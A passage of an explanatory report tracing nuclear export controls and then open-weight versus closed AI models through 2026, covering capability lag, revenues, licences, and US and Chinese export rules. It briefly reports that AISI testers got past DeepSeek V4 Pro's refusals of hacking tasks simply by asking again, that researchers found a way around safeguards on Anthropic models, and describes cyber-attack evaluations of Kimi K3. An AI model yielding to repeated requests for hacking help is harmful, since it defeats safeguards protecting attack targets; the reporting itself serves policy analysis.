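India's 1974 test led seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to start coordinating their sales. Their organisation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. They agree on a list of sensitive equipment and require buyers to accept inspections, and since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless all its nuclear material is under safeguards. The guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group made an exception for India.

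The treaty is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. Regional disputes had also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found disagreement about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors also lost the access they needed to verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium.

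### Forecasts and outcomes

Most people who made public predictions in the 1960s expected far more nuclear powers than there are now. Yusuf collected many of these forecasts. Burr (2012) published two secret forecasts, from 1963 and 1964, in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 more countries could make a few weapons within five years | France and China did |
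| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within a decade | China and Israel |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Six, plus India's test |
| US intelligence, June 1963 | No widespread proliferation within ten years | Correct |
| Leonard Beaton, a British writer, 1966 | As many as 32 by 1995 | Eight |

The secret estimate was more accurate than the public warnings, although the intelligence agencies misjudged individual countries. In October 1964 they thought Israel had probably not yet decided to build a bomb, but its prime minister had made the basic decisions two years earlier.

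Kennedy's number was also a warning, given as he argued for a ban on nuclear tests. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful". A low count today could therefore mean that he was wrong, or that the treaties he wanted worked.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that served a European centrifuge project. He took designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. The Commission was right in 1960 to worry about centrifuges and about research outside American control. The most damaging secrets in this case were about how to produce the material rather than how to design the bomb.

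Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought parts from companies in several countries and had others made in Malaysia, often as single components that attracted little attention. In October 2003 American and European authorities intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

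Libya had also received weapon design documents but failed to enrich a useful amount of uranium, which supports the view that materials are the main barrier. Iran's experience is evidence against this view, since its engineers learned to build the centrifuges themselves and could then expand without the network. Suppliers beyond the reach of export controls were not unusual. Yusuf concludes that foreign assistance was a major factor in the spread of nuclear weapons, and some of the help came from the nuclear powers themselves. The Soviet Union aided China's programme, and France aided Israel's.

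### How many countries wanted the bomb

Controls deserve less credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons if most countries never tried to build them. By 1960 Canada was able to make atomic weapons and had chosen not to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, overlooked this when he claimed that year that no country able to make them had yet resisted the temptation. By 1962 analysts thought Sweden, Japan, West Germany and others could build a bomb within a decade, but none of them did. Yusuf attributes the bad forecasts partly to counting the countries that had the technology instead of those that intended to build a bomb. Many of the countries that could have built one had an American promise of protection, which they might have lost by doing so.

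Some governments that wanted nuclear weapons gave them up. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, under American pressure, and the United States forced Taiwan to end its weapons work in 1988. The United States could act in both cases because it had found out about the work in time and both governments depended on it for defence. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them around 1990, before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

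North Korea had no such protector to lose. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Early American intelligence estimates, which the National Security Archive has also published, had concluded that agreements could restrain national programmes but not stop a determined government.

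## Open-weight and closed AI models, 2019 to 2026

An AI model's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy in hours. From 2019 until well into 2026, the companies that trained the models mostly decided who could have the weights, and several changed their policies.

### From GPT-2 to Llama

OpenAI began as an open developer. At its founding in 2015 it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and share any patents with the world. It gave away its first language model, GPT-1. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write a plausible continuation of almost any passage, but it published only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one, for example in influence campaigns. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

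The next model, GPT-3, came out in 2020, and customers could use it only through an API. Most of the industry followed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that some observers attributed the secrecy to profit rather than safety, because it began just as the models became commercially valuable. Both motives favored the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

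Meta announced its LLaMA model on February 24, 2023. It shared the code and gave the weights to researchers and officials who applied for them. Someone leaked the weights a week later. Meta tried to get the copies taken down, but on July 18 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Nothing forced Meta to do this, even though the leak had ended its control of the first model. Because Meta made its money from advertising, giving away a model lost it no sales and could weaken competitors that sold access to theirs.

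*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls the largest Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. Developers built many variants of it, and by 2024 Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of the Llama family. But in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. A model called Muse Spark Open now appears near the bottom of the open-weight models in Amazon's comparisons.

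### DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Kimi and Ergo

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasoned through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced that kind of model four months earlier. A week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, then the largest such loss in American stock market history. R1 became popular even though it was not the best model for every purpose. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) attributes its popularity to a permissive licence, low running costs and results good enough for many jobs.

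R1 also put pressure on other Chinese developers. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba, which had limited some of its Qwen models to research use, released the next generation under the Apache licence. In September, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

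OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, on August 5, 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. The larger gpt-oss model scores 141 on Epoch AI's combined index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Five Chinese developers had 22 releases ranked above gpt-oss by December on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

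The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in Arena's tests of web page design, and that it cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's previous flagship and outranked it on general text. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that Moonshot's own tests put K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, on some tasks, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Axios headline was an overstatement.

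Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27. The 1.56-terabyte download takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection, but few people own computers that could run the model. In October, Moonshot launched an improved version, K3.1 Pro, which it said it had trained with less material on hacking (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4.

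Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Amazon's customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American supplier, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The largest Western companies had mostly kept their best models closed, so customers who wanted to run a strong model privately usually had to choose a Chinese one.

### How lag is measured

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

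After its release, an open model's lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Ergo, which scored 323, was 175 days behind on its release and 177 two days later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368.

Measuring lag on the day of release therefore makes open models look closest to closed ones. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open model overtook it before K3.1 Pro's weights arrived 100 days later, the open models' lag grew to 194 days, then fell to 64 the next day. The lag over those 100 days would average about 145 days.

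The release-day figures show no steady trend. Raschka puts the largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Other groups have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into an index and averages the lag over every day in a period. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models, used data on how long a task a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its British counterpart, AISI, tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI later did the same, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

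| Measurement (all 2026) | What it tested | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April | Five fields, partly with unpublished tests | 8 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

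### Why the measurements disagree

The biggest reason is that developers train their models to do well on published benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI found a gap of eight months, using tests it had committed to before seeing the results. On a well-known test of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

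*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models trailed closed ones, by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Amazon (2026) reports that on DeepSWE, a published programming benchmark, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Amazon's own Ergo 74.2, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 71. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, the order reversed. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, GPT-6 Astra 80.8, Ergo 65.4 and K3.1 Pro 58.6. Amazon chose those tasks, so they may suit Ergo better than K3.1 Pro, but it had no reason to favour the closed models.

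The measured lag also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. It recalculates both scores many times from random samples of the test data, and the open model needs to come out ahead in only 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

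A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind in June because it matched GPT-5.4, but the best closed model already scored 9 points higher on the same index. CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of V4 Pro.

Open models' lag behind closed ones is different in hacking than in other skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models could do earlier in the year. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the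 software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so with about 20.

All these measurements leave out models that only their developers can test. Raschka and Epoch AI both make this point, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December came from unreleased models. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind the leading companies' unreleased models than any figure in the table shows, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

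Analysts also disagree about the trend. Epoch AI's average lag grew from three months, for the period up to October 2025, to four in 2026. AISI had measured a longer lag in hacking, 6 to 10 months, through most of 2025, but warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single trend line is a mistake, because a closed developer jumps ahead with each new method and the others then work out how it did so. They divide the years since 2022 into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. That finding rests on only two comparisons, and closed developers have improved on the first model by the time anyone matches it.

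### Use and revenue

Companies bill for AI models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Vercel and OpenRouter, which pass developers' requests to many different models, publish figures on which models developers choose. On Vercel, open-weight models handled 56 percent of tokens in August 2026, their first majority (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). On OpenRouter, leading Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that users sent in the week to November 22 (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). In early December, a single version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small and cheap model, processed nearly 78 trillion tokens in a week, while the next most popular model processed 13 trillion (OpenRouter, *LLM Rankings*).

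Both services attract developers who compare prices. Their figures exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run open models on their own computers. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably host much open-model use but do not report it separately, so Lambert relies mainly on figures from three start-ups that mostly host open models. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues note that this is twice the volume of OpenAI's API, but they compare a recent figure for Fireworks with one for OpenAI from March.

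Open models receive a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid use of OpenRouter grew 44-fold but spending grew only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's report did not divide spending between open and closed models, but their share can be roughly estimated from prices. Björkegren cites two studies from 2025 that found open models 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models of similar ability. If that were still true, the 56 percent of Vercel's tokens that went to open models would account for 11 to 28 percent of spending. The real figure is probably lower, because many buyers of closed models choose the newest and most expensive ones.

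The developers' own revenues are further apart. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. CAISI reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but after another doubling it would still be hundreds of times smaller than Anthropic's.

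### What bond prices suggest

Open and closed models may also affect the economy differently, and Björkegren looked for signs of this in the bond market. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term interest rates on US government bonds fell around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed. In theory, rates should rise if investors expect enormous growth or the end of the world, since both make saving less worthwhile. The fall suggested that investors had come to think both outcomes less likely.

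Björkegren added open models, making 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, and tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. All the releases together had no clear effect. The difference between open and closed releases did not depend on the model's quality, how far it was behind the frontier or, for open models, whether it came from China.

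One explanation is that investors expect open models to make many ordinary companies borrow and invest, whereas a few rich companies can pay for closed ones from their own funds. The evidence for any explanation is thin. The rise around open releases is statistically weaker than the fall around closed ones, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. There were so many releases that an average trading day falls within about two of the 31-day windows, and the method has to divide each day's movement between releases. The method also assumes that companies do not time their releases to anything else that moves interest rates, such as economic news.

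### Why firms release weights

Moonshot released K3 partly because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom Krywko interviewed, says that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on computers they already own. The developer gains users it could not have served and can still sell subscriptions and API access to other customers. American restrictions on chip exports make this more attractive to Chinese companies, though Chan does not think they fully explain the strategy.

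Other firms sell something that a free model makes more valuable. Amazon designed Ergo together with its own Trainium chips and offers it through its cloud service. The ordinary version produces just over 400 tokens a second, and a version on Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). Customers may download Ergo and run it elsewhere, but TechCrunch thought it unclear how easy that would be at first (quoted in Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). IBM had a similar reason to pay for Linux. Huawei also had a similar interest in K3.1 Pro and announced that its AI chips could run the model (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

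Reputation matters most to companies that few people have heard of. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad. Credibility can also attract investors. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times its revenue for the previous year.

### Kimi K3's licence

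If a developer gives its model to every cloud company, those companies may make most of the money. Linux's developers faced a similar problem under the GNU licence. Moonshot dealt with the problem by charging.

The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, change and sell the model, with two main conditions. The first applies to companies that give others direct access to the model, for instance through an API. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The second requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, or that gets it through Moonshot or a host Moonshot has certified.

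The first condition applies to a company's total revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. A hospital can therefore run K3 on its own computers for free, but Amazon has to negotiate before it can offer the model to that hospital.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. The licence for its previous generation, K2, contained only the rule about displaying the name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Meta had used a much higher threshold for Llama 2, requiring permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a handful of its largest competitors.

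### Why firms stop

As a company's model improves, releasing its weights means giving up more potential revenue. OpenAI closed its models when they became good enough to sell. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, above every open model at the time and close to OpenAI's best, so Meta now had a model customers might pay for. Alibaba still gives away many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists the large Qwen3-Max and the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

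Developers also have a safety reason to keep models closed, because they cannot recall released weights. This reason, too, is stronger for better models. AISI found that refusals barely hindered its tests of open models. For example, when DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a hacking task, as it sometimes did, the testers asked again.

Chinese developers need money to train new models, and Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all their ways of earning it from free models will last. Government support has helped, but it may not continue. Moonshot has so far found a compromise by releasing its best model and charging the companies that resell it. That works only while cloud companies would rather pay Moonshot than switch to a rival such as GLM or Ergo.

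## Government controls on AI models in the United States and China

In 2025 and 2026 the American and Chinese governments both began to claim some authority over who could have a model's weights. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and imposed the first American export controls on model weights.

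### The 2025 rule and the "published" exemption

Under the framework, a developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number that no open-weight model was known to have reached. The framework exempted recipients based in the closest allied countries and any model whose weights the developer had published. American export rules do not cover "published" information, which roughly means information that anyone can obtain and pass on, such as a file on a public website. The framework also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, because a licence cannot protect abilities that anyone can get by downloading an open model.

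Because of the exemption, a developer that needed permission to send its weights to one company in India could have posted them for the whole world without asking anyone. Commercial interest kept the leading companies from doing that, and the Commerce Department thought that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration told agencies to encourage open-weight models but left developers to decide whether to release them. The government also started a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the Biden framework as largely defensive and the Trump policy as more aggressive and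 transactional.

The "published" exemption also helps Chinese developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes two Chinese legal scholars who noticed that a company in Beijing publishes its weights, in the American legal sense, when it uploads them to Hugging Face. American export law then does not apply to the weights.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

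The next American control, which applied to a service, came on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do freely, and it takes effect without the public consultation that usually comes before a regulation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

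Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreigner could use either model. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology within the United States as an export to that person's country.

Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Many customers are companies whose programs send requests on behalf of thousands of people. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users, including Americans.

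A second letter, on June 26, let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the model used by the customer in the lawsuit described below. On June 30 the Commerce Department ended the controls on both models after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

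The letter's legal basis was uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the department power over technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, counts commercial AI among them. The letter relied on that law's provision for emerging technologies, and on a regulation against supplying the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' abilities gave officials a reason to worry about those services, but they know of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. They also point out that the law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one.

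Customers receive answers from Fable 5 but not its weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over this remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power, but legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already hold. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The order's withdrawal probably left the court little to decide, so the department could make the same claim again.

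Mayer Brown suggests that officials could replace such letters with a published list of the technical features that make a model subject to control. Developers would then know in advance whether a planned model needed a licence.

### China's draft export catalogue

China's government had until then mostly encouraged open weights. Cheung and Wang trace this partly to the shortage of computing power, which was also one reason Moonshot published K3. They add that Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to a model they can examine, and that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

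A model that foreign hackers can download may be used against China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing is more likely to restrict releases because of cyberattacks than because of political dissent, since the state already watches its internet closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. In May 2026, Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Developers would register ordinary models with the government, frontier models would need a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed. By July, the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

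On October 16 the ministry, together with the science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue, translated by the American research centre CSET as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a larger number. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes the previous revision, in July 2025, which dropped traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added battery and gallium technologies.

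A large AI model would be restricted if it reached 10²⁶ training operations (the same figure as in the abandoned American framework) or two trillion parameters (individual weights), or if it ranked in the world's top ten on leading public evaluations at the time of export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex and the ministry's explanation in enough detail to show how the rules would treat different ways of supplying a model.

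| Way of supplying the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No control |
| A small version on the user's own device | No control |
| A model already public through open release | No control |
| A new open-weight release of a restricted model | Licence, which the ministry would grant automatically |
| A restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
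| A restricted model installed on a foreign customer's computers | Licence |
| A model trained on China's "core data", then offered as a service | Export banned |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's data law. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work among the banned exports.

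China's treatment of APIs is the opposite of the American order in June, which counted remote use as an export. Each government's position suits its own industry. Chinese developers want foreign customers for their APIs, and a rule against remote use would cost them that revenue. The strongest American models are available only as services, so only a control on services could have kept foreigners from using them.

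Under automatic licensing, developers could still release open models, but the ministry would know about each release beforehand, and officials could stop granting licences automatically without writing a new system. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, similarly argues that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of open models but is not doing so. The ministry calls the revision routine. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry also said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

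One part of the plan applied at once, requiring companies to register with the ministry from October 16 before exporting anything on the proposed list. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that the requirement lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public comments closed on November 15, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, exporters of open weights have to tell the state what they are releasing but do not need its consent.

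### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first major test of the registration period. It has about three trillion parameters, so the size test alone would make it a restricted model, but its weights still came out on November 4.

Moonshot had limited the model in a different way. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews, the company removed hacking material from the training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, and a similar version trained without these limits scored 90.5 percent. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the filtered model failed twice as many tasks.

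Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse because it leaves less ability for users to uncover. A model trained to refuse still has the ability, and AISI's testers got past DeepSeek's refusals simply by asking again. Anyone who holds the weights can still train K3.1 Pro on the missing material, but they need the data, the skill and a good deal of computing power.

The filtered model was still better at hacking than Kimi K3, which Moonshot released without these precautions. Moonshot said its aim was not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises each time a closed company releases a model that is better at hacking, so Moonshot can then release a somewhat better one too without breaking its own rule.

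The draft catalogue would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have decided to filter its data before the draft came out, since developers choose their data before training begins, but it could have done so because it expected such rules.

### American options on Chinese weights

By July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries or labels showing where a model came from. The simplest step is a ban on government purchases. On October 20, ChinaTechNews reported that Washington had ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek. Such an order binds only the government, which had not always been careful about which models it used. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search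 proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

The Entity List, which the Commerce Department used against Huawei in 2019, restricts what Americans may send to a company but not what they may download from it. The department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, saying that its research helped China's military. The company kept releasing its GLM models, and Americans kept using them. A listing can, however, make it harder for a developer to buy the chips for its next model.

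Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. In November, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, described a milder plan to make US companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, which might embarrass some into stopping. Officials hoped this would avoid angering American industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the plan had much support.

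A disclosure rule would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The programming company Anysphere built its Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters uses Alibaba's Qwen but says that it "substantially retrained" the model. The rule would apply to a large part of the software industry if it covered every descendant of a Chinese model, but exempting retrained models would make it easy to avoid.

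The companies and their critics are also worried about different things. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, answered that approved American providers run its Chinese models, so its data stays separate and protected. That arrangement addresses spying through a foreign server but not hidden behaviour in the weights, and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own computers. Others fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Beijing cannot cut off a model a company has already downloaded, but it could withhold the next version.

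More than 200 companies and organisations had argued against restrictions in July, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter does not mention China. The signatories accept that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", fund computing power and shared data, and treat distillation as a normal technique, using narrower laws against its unlawful forms.

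Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or applications, which are complements to a free model. This explains why companies with closed flagship models signed, though it does not make the signatories wrong. Their comparison with open source software is weaker on security than on cost. When a volunteer finds a flaw in Linux, the repair protects everyone who installs it. But if a researcher finds that an open-weight model will help criminals, the criminals can keep using it even after the developer releases an improved version.

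### Whether weights are speech

If Congress or the Commerce Department required a licence to publish weights, an American developer would probably challenge it under the First Amendment. The strongest precedent is the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger* that encryption source code is speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court also said that creating and sharing information is speech. Weights are information too. Researchers publish them so that others can check results, and study them to learn how a model represents ideas. The licence would also be a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment after publication.

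The counterargument is that weights, unlike source code, are not written to be read. A programmer chooses each line of source code and another programmer can follow it, but an algorithm sets a model's billions or trillions of weights, and no person can read them as an argument. In this respect they are closer to object code, on which the majority in *Bernstein* took no position. People download weights chiefly to run them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York upheld a court order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The court treated the program as speech but allowed the ban because it was aimed at what the program did. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

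No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Even if they are, the government could win under the test that courts apply to rules about function. It would have to show that the rule served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Under *Junger*, it would also have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would actually reduce it. A licence requirement for a few models that had shown a dangerous ability in testing might pass, but a ban on all open weights almost certainly would not. The government would also find it hard to justify blocking an American release if an equally capable Chinese model were already on Hugging Face, because blocking it would prevent little harm.

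Foreign companies operating abroad cannot claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from foreigners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Since 1988, Congress has also barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to stop trade in "informational materials". Judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody knows whether model weights count as informational materials. If they do, sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for a service but not from downloading Kimi. Congress could pass a law that goes further, as it did against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

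### Chips and the reach of each control

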